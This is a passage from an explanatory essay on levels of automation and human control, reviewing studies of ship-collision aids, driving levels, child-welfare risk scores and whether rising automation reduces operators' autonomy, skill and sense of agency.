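Participants steered a simulated ship that was about to collide with another. A program called Caskade recommended a direction, and the participant then had eight seconds to choose a turn. Caskade is at level 4 of the ten-level list because it suggests one option and leaves the action to the human. It gave the wrong direction in 4 of the 32 trials that needed a turn. Participants knew it made mistakes, but not how many.

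In an earlier study, people followed a similar program only 71% of the time, although it was right 87% of the time. Someone who always followed Caskade's recommendations would choose correctly in 28 of the 32 trials, compared with about 21 for someone who rejected 29% of them at random and turned the other way.

In the first new experiment, 72 students received instructions explaining which factors Caskade considered. They followed its advice more often and performed better than people in the earlier study. Pharmer and colleagues attribute this to transparency, but the program had also been changed to give some preference to turning right, in line with the rule that a ship should pass behind the other one. People in the earlier study had already followed 89% of recommendations to turn right and 63% of those to turn left. The students may have followed Caskade more because it more often recommended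 what they would have done anyway.

In the second experiment, half the participants could also see Caskade's confidence rating for each recommendation, but this brought no benefit. People followed the advice less on harder problems, where the program was less reliable. Pharmer and colleagues had expected people to depend on the program more when they found a problem difficult. Caskade stayed at level 4 throughout, so its level couldn't have predicted any of these differences.

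In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* (2025), Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue that higher levels make it harder for people to stay mentally engaged. If a program analyses a case and recommends a decision, the person mostly has to make sense of a conclusion they had no part in reaching. The paper does not test this argument with an experiment.

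Engagement can also change while the level stays the same. Like the EDPS, Holmberg and colleagues discuss having people record their own judgement before they see the computer's. They call such deliberate obstacles "friction", but doubt that this one fully solves the problem, because the person still has to interpret a separate analysis afterwards. They also accept that a low level doesn't guarantee an engaged decision-maker.

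The older experiments' implications for generative AI are even less clear. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, point out that generative AI automates all four stages at once, for untrained people and in almost any subject. The classic experiments involved people trained for one limited task. Pak and colleagues therefore leave open whether effects such as the lumberjack effect persist, get stronger or change.

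Bainbridge's problem of checking the machine seems relevant to generative AI. *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) describes users who now evaluate work instead of producing it, often with little background information and more output than they can check. The loss of skill may depend on the user. A lawyer who always has a chatbot draft contracts may get worse at drafting them, but a shopkeeper who could never draft one has no such skill to lose.

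### Whether levels can guide design

Even if levels predict performance badly, they might still help engineers choose a design. Critics have doubted this as well.

Sidney Dekker and David Woods objected in 2002 that dividing a job between a person and a machine changes the person's share. An air traffic controller who gets a list of conflicts from a machine may look at the screen differently, plan around the list, and need to learn when to distrust it. Dekker and Woods thought engineers should ask how people and machines can work well together instead of who should do what.

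Jamieson and Skraaning agree that the levels leave out important questions. Examples from their work on highly automated nuclear plants include whether operators should deal with many separate automatic agents or with one that represents them all, and whether one crew member should communicate with the agents or everyone should be able to hear. They found no useful guidance on these questions in research on levels.

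Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, summarises a defence of levels by Endsley, who considers them useful but wants a model that covers more of the design. In Endsley's model, the level is one variable alongside others such as the interface. This seems a reasonable answer to Dekker and Woods. An engineer still has to decide whether a relief valve closes by itself or waits for an operator, and a list of levels quickly shows the alternatives. But once the engineer has picked one, the list doesn't help them work out how the operator's job will change.

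Johnson, Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich would start from interdependence, or what the human and the machine need from each other. Suppose a submersible's arm can measure how firmly it is gripping a sunken instrument, and the operator can see on the video that the handle is rusty. Whoever decides how hard to grip needs both pieces of information, so the engineer has to give the arm a way to display the force and the operator a way to tell the arm about the rust. An arm that waits for approval is at level 5 whether or not it has these features.

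An analysis of this kind still ends with a division of the work, so designers still have to choose a level. Kaber suggests that engineers use a taxonomy of levels to list the feasible divisions when they first think about a system, then study interdependence during detailed design and prototype testing. They risk settling on a level too early. If they decide at the start that the arm will grip unless the operator presses "no", they may never think of giving the operator a way to mention the rust.

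In 2018, Kaber also criticised the levels, arguing that they have little value for design unless researchers can connect them to how people perform. Kaber was concerned that experiments gave inconsistent results, and proposed making the levels more detailed by describing the performance, workload and awareness to expect at each one, both in normal conditions and when something goes wrong.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone could collect enough data to predict performance from levels of automation. The GALA framework, for example, has six levels for each of four stages, which gives 1,296 possible profiles. Testing each profile on 20 people would take 25,920 participants for a single task, even without varying the display or how often the machine failed. Researchers could test a small selection, but they would then need a good theory to predict the rest, and critics dispute the existing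 theory.

Kaber also argues that levels are handy and that researchers shouldn't give them up without a replacement. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that critics can show that a theory fails without having a better one. Their reply is fair when levels are used to predict performance, but it is a less convincing reason to stop using them to describe systems, since a rough description can be useful even if it predicts nothing.

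Some practitioners have found the levels too rough even as a description. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US aviation report on airlines that based their policies on a strict hierarchy of levels and later abandoned it. Pilots can turn on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately, and no single ranking fits all the combinations. The revised policies let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

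According to EE World, Sheridan predicts in a commentary on Kaber's 2018 article that designing large systems will remain a matter "mostly of experience, art, and iterative trial and error."

### Driving levels

Many more people have heard of the levels for automated cars than of the other scales, and it is easy to read them as a promise about what a car will do. Endsley (2018), in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, sums up a version from the US road safety regulator:

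| Level | Endsley's summary, paraphrased |
|---|---|
| 0 | The human does all the driving |
| 1 | The car gives some assistance |
| 2 | The human has to monitor the car and intervene |
| 3 | The car drives itself some of the time |
| 4 | The car drives itself |

Level 2 mainly describes what the driver must do. But a buyer who knows only that the car is halfway up the scale may expect it to handle half of the difficult situations, or to give a warning before it needs help. Level 3 has a similar problem, because "some of the time" helps drivers only if they know which times. Canellas and Haga report that Sheridan's objection to these categories covered communication as well as design.

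A higher level doesn't mean a safer car either. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that the SAE scale leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance. A car's ability to brake for a child in the road doesn't raise its level, although it probably matters more for safety than whether the car can change lanes by itself.

Kaber describes how automated cars could recreate Bainbridge's problem among drivers, who have far less training than plant operators. Early systems handle frequent, minor hazards, such as drifting slightly out of a lane, but drivers still have to take over at a moment's notice for complicated ones. If drivers lose the skill to handle moderately difficult hazards before engineers can automate the response, neither the driver nor the car will handle those hazards well for a time.

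Whether this happens depends partly on what drivers do while the car is steering. Tesla's manual specifies a posture for them, but Kaber doubts that many people will keep to it, and the car's level of automation is the same whether they do or not.

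## Whether human autonomy falls as automation rises

It is easy to conclude from the ten levels of the Sheridan-Verplank scale that people lose autonomy as automation rises. That argument has three premises:

1. Control over a decision is a fixed quantity, so whatever the machine gains, the human loses.
2. A level of automation measures how much the human has lost.
3. A person with less control has less autonomy.

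If all three premises were true, we could conclude without observing a benefits office that moving it from level 5 to level 6 would make its officers less autonomous. Each premise is true in some cases, but none is true in general. The "human" in the argument is also usually the operator, and automation may affect a claimant or a patient differently.

### Control as a fixed quantity

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects the idea of a single line from human control to computer automation, which he acknowledges one of his own textbooks used. He replaces it with a chart that has one axis for how much the computer automates and another for how much the human controls.

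A phone camera combines a lot of automation with a lot of human control. It sets the focus and aperture and compensates for shaking hands, while the user frames the picture on the screen and chooses when to take it. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person standing behind it, the user can tap on the person to change the focus. Riding a bicycle involves a lot of human control and little automation, which people often prefer because they enjoy the skill. An airbag involves a lot of automation and little human control, because nobody has time to approve its release in a crash.

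Land mines are low in both human control and automation, which is a problem for the first premise. A soldier who buries a mine gives up control over who steps on it, but the mine doesn't gain that control. Control can also pass from one person to another. Automatic lifts ended the attendant's control over the doors and floors, but they let passengers choose a floor themselves instead of asking for it.

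Shneiderman also describes four ways to give pain relief to a patient after surgery:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, and a simple lock prevents another dose for 6 to 10 minutes | The patient squeezes a trigger, and the machine works out a suitable dose from sensors and medical data and explains the limits |
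| **Low human control** | A drip delivers a fixed amount | The machine chooses every dose, although its sensors can't tell how much pain the patient feels |

He prefers the design at the top right. It would let patients ask for relief when they need it, protect them from overdose, and let a hospital control centre monitor hundreds of devices.

A defender of the first premise could reply that a single final choice still has to belong to someone. If the patient wants a double dose and the machine calculates that a single dose is the safe maximum, only one of them can determine the dose. Shneiderman's own example supports this reply. The patient controls both the size and the timing of the dose with the simple trigger, within the limits of the lock, but the machine sets the size in the more automated design. The camera's user and software likewise control mostly different things, and a user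 who taps to change the focus takes that choice back from the software.

The reply is right about single choices, the kind Sheridan and Verplank rated. It doesn't show that control over a whole task is fixed, because automation can change which choices a person can make. Someone who has never heard of an aperture can now decide how a photograph should look. A patient who cares much more about comfort and safety than about setting the dose could reasonably feel more in control with the advanced device.

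It is hard to say how much more, since Shneiderman offers no way to measure either axis and calls for research to develop one. He also accepts that combining high control with high automation is not always the right goal. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), which restates the framework, recommends aiming for both "often" and considering where a task needs quick action and where people need to learn.

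### Formal and effective control

Levels of automation mostly describe formal control, so a higher level doesn't necessarily mean that the human has less actual control. Even formal control doesn't always fall as the level rises. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) compares a weapon that fires only if a human authorises it (management by consent) with one that fires unless a human aborts (management by exception). These are one level apart, but in the model the human makes the final decision in both cases.

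As the Patriot's operators found, having the final say gives people little control if they lack the time or information to use it. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) warns that, for the same reason, reserving moral decisions for people can give them an impossible task. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) argues that people should keep ultimate authority over ethical judgements, but notes that autonomous systems can act too fast for anyone to supervise directly.

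Effective control can also differ between two people with the same authority. Suppose two officers use the draft version of the benefits software, in which no decision takes effect until an officer signs it. Each reviews 1,000 drafts, 50 of which contain an error. The first officer corrects 40 of the errors and the second corrects 5. Both work at level 5, but the first leaves 10 claimants with a wrong decision and the second leaves 45.

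The difference would hardly show in the signing rate. If neither officer changes a correct draft, the first signs 960 drafts unchanged and the second signs 995.

Counting the changes can be misleading too, because an operator can have a lot of effective control and use it badly. Suppose the second officer also spoils 35 drafts that were correct. Both officers have now changed 40 drafts, and in that sense they have made an equally large difference. But the second officer's claimants end up with 80 wrong decisions, 30 more than if nobody had reviewed the drafts.

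Raising the level of automation may still reduce a particular person's control. If the office moves the first officer to the one-day version, the deadline might cut the officer's corrections from 40 to 30. But at level 6, the officer would still correct six times as many errors as the colleague at level 5. So the level is a poor guide to how much an operator contributes, unless the people and their working conditions stay the same.

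### What officials do with algorithmic advice

A common fear is that automation bias will make officials behave like the second officer. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants imagined that they were on a school board and had to choose which of three new teachers would not get a permanent contract. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance.

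The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which source to believe. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the scores and told the rest that human consultants had produced them. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate. Automation bias would make people follow the score more often when they thought it came from an algorithm.

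| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 members of the public | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 members of the public | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The differences in the first two experiments were not statistically significant. The civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm (p = 0.006). In all three experiments, the great majority instead dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation.

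In the second and third experiments, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also looked for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. For some participants, they gave the teacher with the lowest score a Moroccan surname. Among members of the public of Dutch descent, 12.3% followed the score against that teacher, compared with 8.6% when the teacher had a Dutch surname. This difference is significant in a one-tailed test (p = 0.042) but not in a two-tailed one (p = 0.083), so the evidence for it is weak. The effect was no stronger for the algorithm's scores than for the consultants'.

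The civil servants did the opposite, following the score against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher 5.0% of the time and against the Dutch teacher 8.3% of the time. They took part in February 2021, a month after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority's algorithm used nationality to select families for investigation. A third of them mentioned the scandal when asked about public bodies' use of algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made them more alert to discrimination. The civil servants may also have wanted to look fair, especially because the panel that invited them had links to the government.

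The experiments are good evidence that people don't obey a score just because it comes from a computer. But each participant made only one decision, with a written evaluation next to the score. An officer with 300 drafts a day may have no second opinion to compare them with. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also warn that officials may defer more after using a system that is usually right.

Interviews with people who do this kind of work also found little deference to automated tools. Snow, in *From satisficing to artificing* (2021), spoke to 13 practitioners in children's services in the UK and the US about three tools that flag or score children at risk. Nine combined the tool with their own judgement, five ignored it, and one deferred to it, with some people counted more than once because they did more than one of these.

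The one who deferred would immediately investigate a child with five warning flags, even though her own meetings with the child had not worried her. Snow suggests she may simply have been cautious, which is common in child protection. One of those who ignored a tool had visited a school to discuss a high-risk child and learned that the child had died. She had repeatedly complained that the data were out of date, and saw no sign that anyone would fix them.

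Ignoring a tool preserves an official's independence but doesn't necessarily improve decisions. Several of the practitioners who ignored the tools misunderstood them, for example by assuming they couldn't use case notes. Those who combined the tool with their own judgement also had biases. Some said they would treat a low-risk child more cautiously if a similar case had gone wrong the week before.

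Thirteen people are too few to show how common each response is, and five of them were not yet using the tool, so they could only predict their response. The interviews are more useful for showing what might affect the response. People were more willing to use a tool critically if they understood it and could suggest improvements, neither of which affects the tool's level of automation.

### When the score was wrong

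A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created a more realistic test. The county's child-welfare hotline uses a tool that scores each report of possible abuse or neglect from 1 to 20, and a call worker decides whether to investigate. If the tool predicts a very high risk that the authorities will remove a child from home, it labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it. For a time, the fault fed wrong data into the tool, and workers saw some wrong scores without knowing it.

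In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the county introduced the tool. Recalculating the scores with correct data let them see how workers had responded to the mistakes.

The workers had taken the tool into account. They still investigated about 45% of reports, but they chose different ones. Among cases whose correct score called for a mandatory investigation, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

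They hadn't followed the tool blindly either. They investigated 66% of the cases it labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. They were even better at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Later visits supported these choices. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

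The screeners had effective control because they heard the call and could look up the family's records, which were correct even when the tool had misread them. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether workers who started after the tool came into use would do as well.

The workers may not have caught most of the mistakes. They still investigated more than half of the cases with a false mandatory label, although some of those families may have needed a visit for reasons the tool didn't consider. Except at the top of the scale, they were also much less likely to notice scores that were too high. The "correct" score was only what the tool would have predicted with the right data, and that prediction could also have been wrong about a child.

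In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that the workers' discretion in the same county also reduced racial disparities, compared with the decisions the tool would have made on its own.

### A trial with 4,681 children

Neither study of Allegheny County can show whether the tool made children safer, but Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a similar tool in a randomised trial in Colorado, described in *Better Together*. The trial followed 4,681 children whose families had been reported to child protection services. Small teams of social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, they could see the tool's score from 1 to 20. They didn't have to look at the score or follow it, but they consulted it in at least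 73% of the cases where it was available.

Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of harm, based on six kinds of hospital visit, was also 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). The reductions didn't come from investigating more families or concentrating on the children with high scores. The teams' notes suggest that the score summarised a family's history and left them more time to consider what had changed and what the caller had just reported, which the tool didn't use.

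The p-value is close to the usual threshold, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The trial also had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because that would have been illegal and impractical. Grimon and Mills used statistical methods to estimate how such a system would have performed, and concluded that the workers with the score probably did better than it would have.

The trial is a problem for the first two premises. The teams with the score had more automated analysis than the other teams but the same authority. If the estimates are right, those teams were better at protecting children, which was their goal. Their effective control therefore seems to have increased along with the automation.

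### Keeping the decision but following the advice

Unlike these studies of public decisions, many experiments in aviation and medicine have found that people rely too much on machines. Chugunova and Sele (2020), in *We and It*, reviewed 118 experiments on how people interact with machines and found plenty of evidence of such over-reliance. In one experiment, when a detection program failed to mark cancers on mammograms, specialists missed more of them with the program than without it. In another, a spellchecker led good writers to miss mistakes and to change words that were already right.

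The difference may come from working conditions. People seem more likely to over-rely on automation when they are handling several tasks at once, and less likely when they know they will have to answer for the result. A child-welfare team that discusses each family has more chance to question a score than a pilot has to question an automated system while flying the aircraft.

Chugunova and Sele also found that people resist giving up the decision itself. In one series of experiments, participants could either forecast business students' success themselves or leave it to an algorithm. Many who had seen the algorithm make mistakes chose their own forecasts, even though the algorithm's were more accurate. People became more willing to use an algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. In a medical study, resistance to AI disappeared when it supported a human provider instead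 of replacing one.

Chugunova and Sele suggest that people are happy to take a machine's advice as long as they feel they make the final decision, though they note that few studies have tested this explanation directly. If it is right, people care more about formal control than effective control. They may object strongly to a system at level 7 but accept one at level 5, even if they then approve almost everything it proposes.

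### Delegating by choice

The third premise is that less control means less autonomy. But people often have good reasons of their own to let someone or something else decide.

Suppose an officer chooses to let the software settle every case where an address is out of date, so they can spend the afternoon on disputed claims. They know how the software will treat the cases and can take them back at any time. They have given up control over those cases, but they are using their own judgement about how to do their job. If a manager imposed the same arrangement and the officer thought it was a bad idea, the level of automation would be the same but the officer would be less autonomous.

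People can also make a decision in advance. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* gives the example of a torpedo, which carries out a moral decision that people made before it was launched. The paper places such machines at one end of a spectrum and machines that make moral decisions themselves at the other. The software that applies the officer's instruction about addresses could move along this spectrum over time. If it starts to treat a hostel as an out-of-date address, it is making decisions about homeless claimants that the officer never considered.

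Delegating to a machine can be unwelcome even when it works. In an experiment described by Chugunova and Sele, participants chose whether another person or an algorithm would do a calculation that earned money for a third person. They preferred the human and punished others who chose the algorithm. Neither their trust in the algorithm nor its usefulness explained this. They apparently thought that some decisions about other people should stay with a human. An official might therefore have moral as well as practical reasons to refuse to delegate.

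### Losing the skill to decide

Delegation can reduce autonomy later even if it was freely chosen. An officer who gets out of practice, like Bainbridge's plant operators, may still be allowed to switch off the software but no longer be able to do the job without it.

The review *Change in Human (Moral) Decision-Making and Performance with Intelligent Machines* (2023) cites evidence that automation can erode flying and flight-planning skills. It also describes an experiment by Endsley and Kiris in which people took longer to make navigation decisions after unexpectedly losing automated help. In a later experiment by Manzey and colleagues, people who had used the highest level of automation had the most difficulty returning to manual work.

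The results on unexpected takeovers are weaker evidence of lost skill than they seem. People who suddenly have to take over may be slow because they haven't been following the situation, and they may recover within minutes. Losing a skill takes longer than losing track of a situation and is harder to reverse.

The effect on autonomy also depends on which skill a person loses. Few people would say that a photographer who has forgotten how to set an aperture is less autonomous in any important way. An officer who can no longer tell whether a claim is suspicious has a more serious problem, because they need that skill to judge the software's drafts. Without an independent view, they might keep signing the drafts even if they would like to disagree more often.

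New officers may never learn to assess claims on their own. An office could reduce this risk by having them assess some claims without the software. That would preserve their ability to disagree with it later, and the level of automation for the other claims would stay the same.

### Feeling in control

Automation can also affect the sense of agency, which is the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, tested this with 13 people in a flight simulator. None of them had any particular expertise in flying. When another aircraft appeared in their path, they had to avoid it by changing course, with one of four levels of help:

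| Level | Choosing the new course | Setting it | Pressing the button to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Participant | Participant | Participant |
| 2 | Computer | Participant | Participant |
| 3 | Computer | Computer | Participant |
| 4 | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Participants rated how strongly they felt that they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 to 3. As a less direct measure of their sense of agency, they also estimated the time between the start of the manoeuvre and a message reporting whether it had worked. The real delay was 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds. People tend to perceive the delay between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than it is, so a longer estimate suggests a weaker sense of agency.

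At each higher level, participants felt less responsible for the manoeuvre and gave longer estimates of the delay, although the level had no clear effect on estimates for the shortest delay. At level 4 they had no button to press and had to time the delay from a light and a sound, which could have affected their estimates. But the pattern also held across the first three levels, so their sense of agency fell even when they pressed the same button and had the same formal control over whether the manoeuvre went ahead.

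This is the best evidence here for a link between the level of automation and people's experience of control. But the sample was small, and the ratings may simply have been accurate, since participants did contribute less at the higher levels. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* reports that a system's reliability can also change how much control people feel, even when the level of automation stays the same.

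People's sense of agency can also weaken when no machine is involved. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment in which people who obeyed an order felt less agency than those who chose freely, and people who gave orders felt less agency than when they acted themselves. Someone who gives an order hasn't lost their autonomy, even if the result feels less like their own work. In another experiment, people felt more agency when they had more options, which may be relevant to levels 2 to 4 of the ten-level scale, where the list of options gets shorter.

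A feeling of control can also be mistaken. The officer who corrects only 5 of 50 errors may feel fully in charge because they sign every decision and don't know about the other 45.

The evidence on responsibility is more mixed. Chugunova and Sele describe one experiment in which people were more willing to shift responsibility to an automated teammate than to a human one. In another, participants divided money, and sharing the decision with a computer did not significantly change how responsible they felt. Observers may be more lenient than the people involved. In one study, observers blamed a doctor less for a bad decision if the doctor had followed an automated recommendation.

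A weaker feeling of responsibility could affect officials' autonomy if they stop thinking of the decisions as theirs and no longer look for reasons of their own. But the feeling alone doesn't show that this has happened. An officer might feel that the software wrote a letter and still check every line.

### The person the decision affects

The operator's autonomy and the affected person's autonomy can change in opposite directions. Suppose an officer decides every claim by hand and sends letters that give no reasons. The office then replaces the officer with software at level 10. The new letters list the records the software used, and claimants can correct a wrong address online and get a new decision the same day. Claimants now have a way to understand and influence the decisions, even though the officer no longer has any control over them.

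The change could just as easily hurt claimants. If the software could not record that a claimant was in hospital, the claimant could no longer explain this to an officer free to make an exception. Claimants need to know what happened, have a chance to respond, and be able to plan their lives around the result. The ten levels cover none of these needs. EU data protection law gives people some rights to contest a decision only if a computer made it alone, so removing the officer from the decision can give a claimant an additional right on paper.

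In the Colorado trial, the social workers had the same authority with or without the score, but the families' chances of being investigated changed. Without the score, teams investigated Black children much more often than other children, even after Grimon and Mills accounted for differences in risk. With the score, they investigated low-scoring Black children about as rarely as other low-scoring children. Because an investigation is a serious intrusion into family life, the more automated process may have given these families some freedom. However, the sample included only about 170 Black children, and Grimon and Mills advise caution.

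The families had no say in whether a team used the score. Those the teams didn't investigate often never learned that anyone had reported them. Their treatment may have improved, but they had no more influence over the decision than before.

Experiments on automated managers show why acceptance isn't a good measure of autonomy either. Chugunova and Sele describe one in which people did a tedious task on the orders of either a human or a robot. People protested earlier and more often against the robot, but about half of those it instructed still continued to the end. In a field experiment at Alibaba, warehouse workers thought lists of items to collect were fairer when an algorithm distributed them than when a human manager did, and productivity rose. The workers may well have been right about the fairness, but they still had to collect whatever was on the list.
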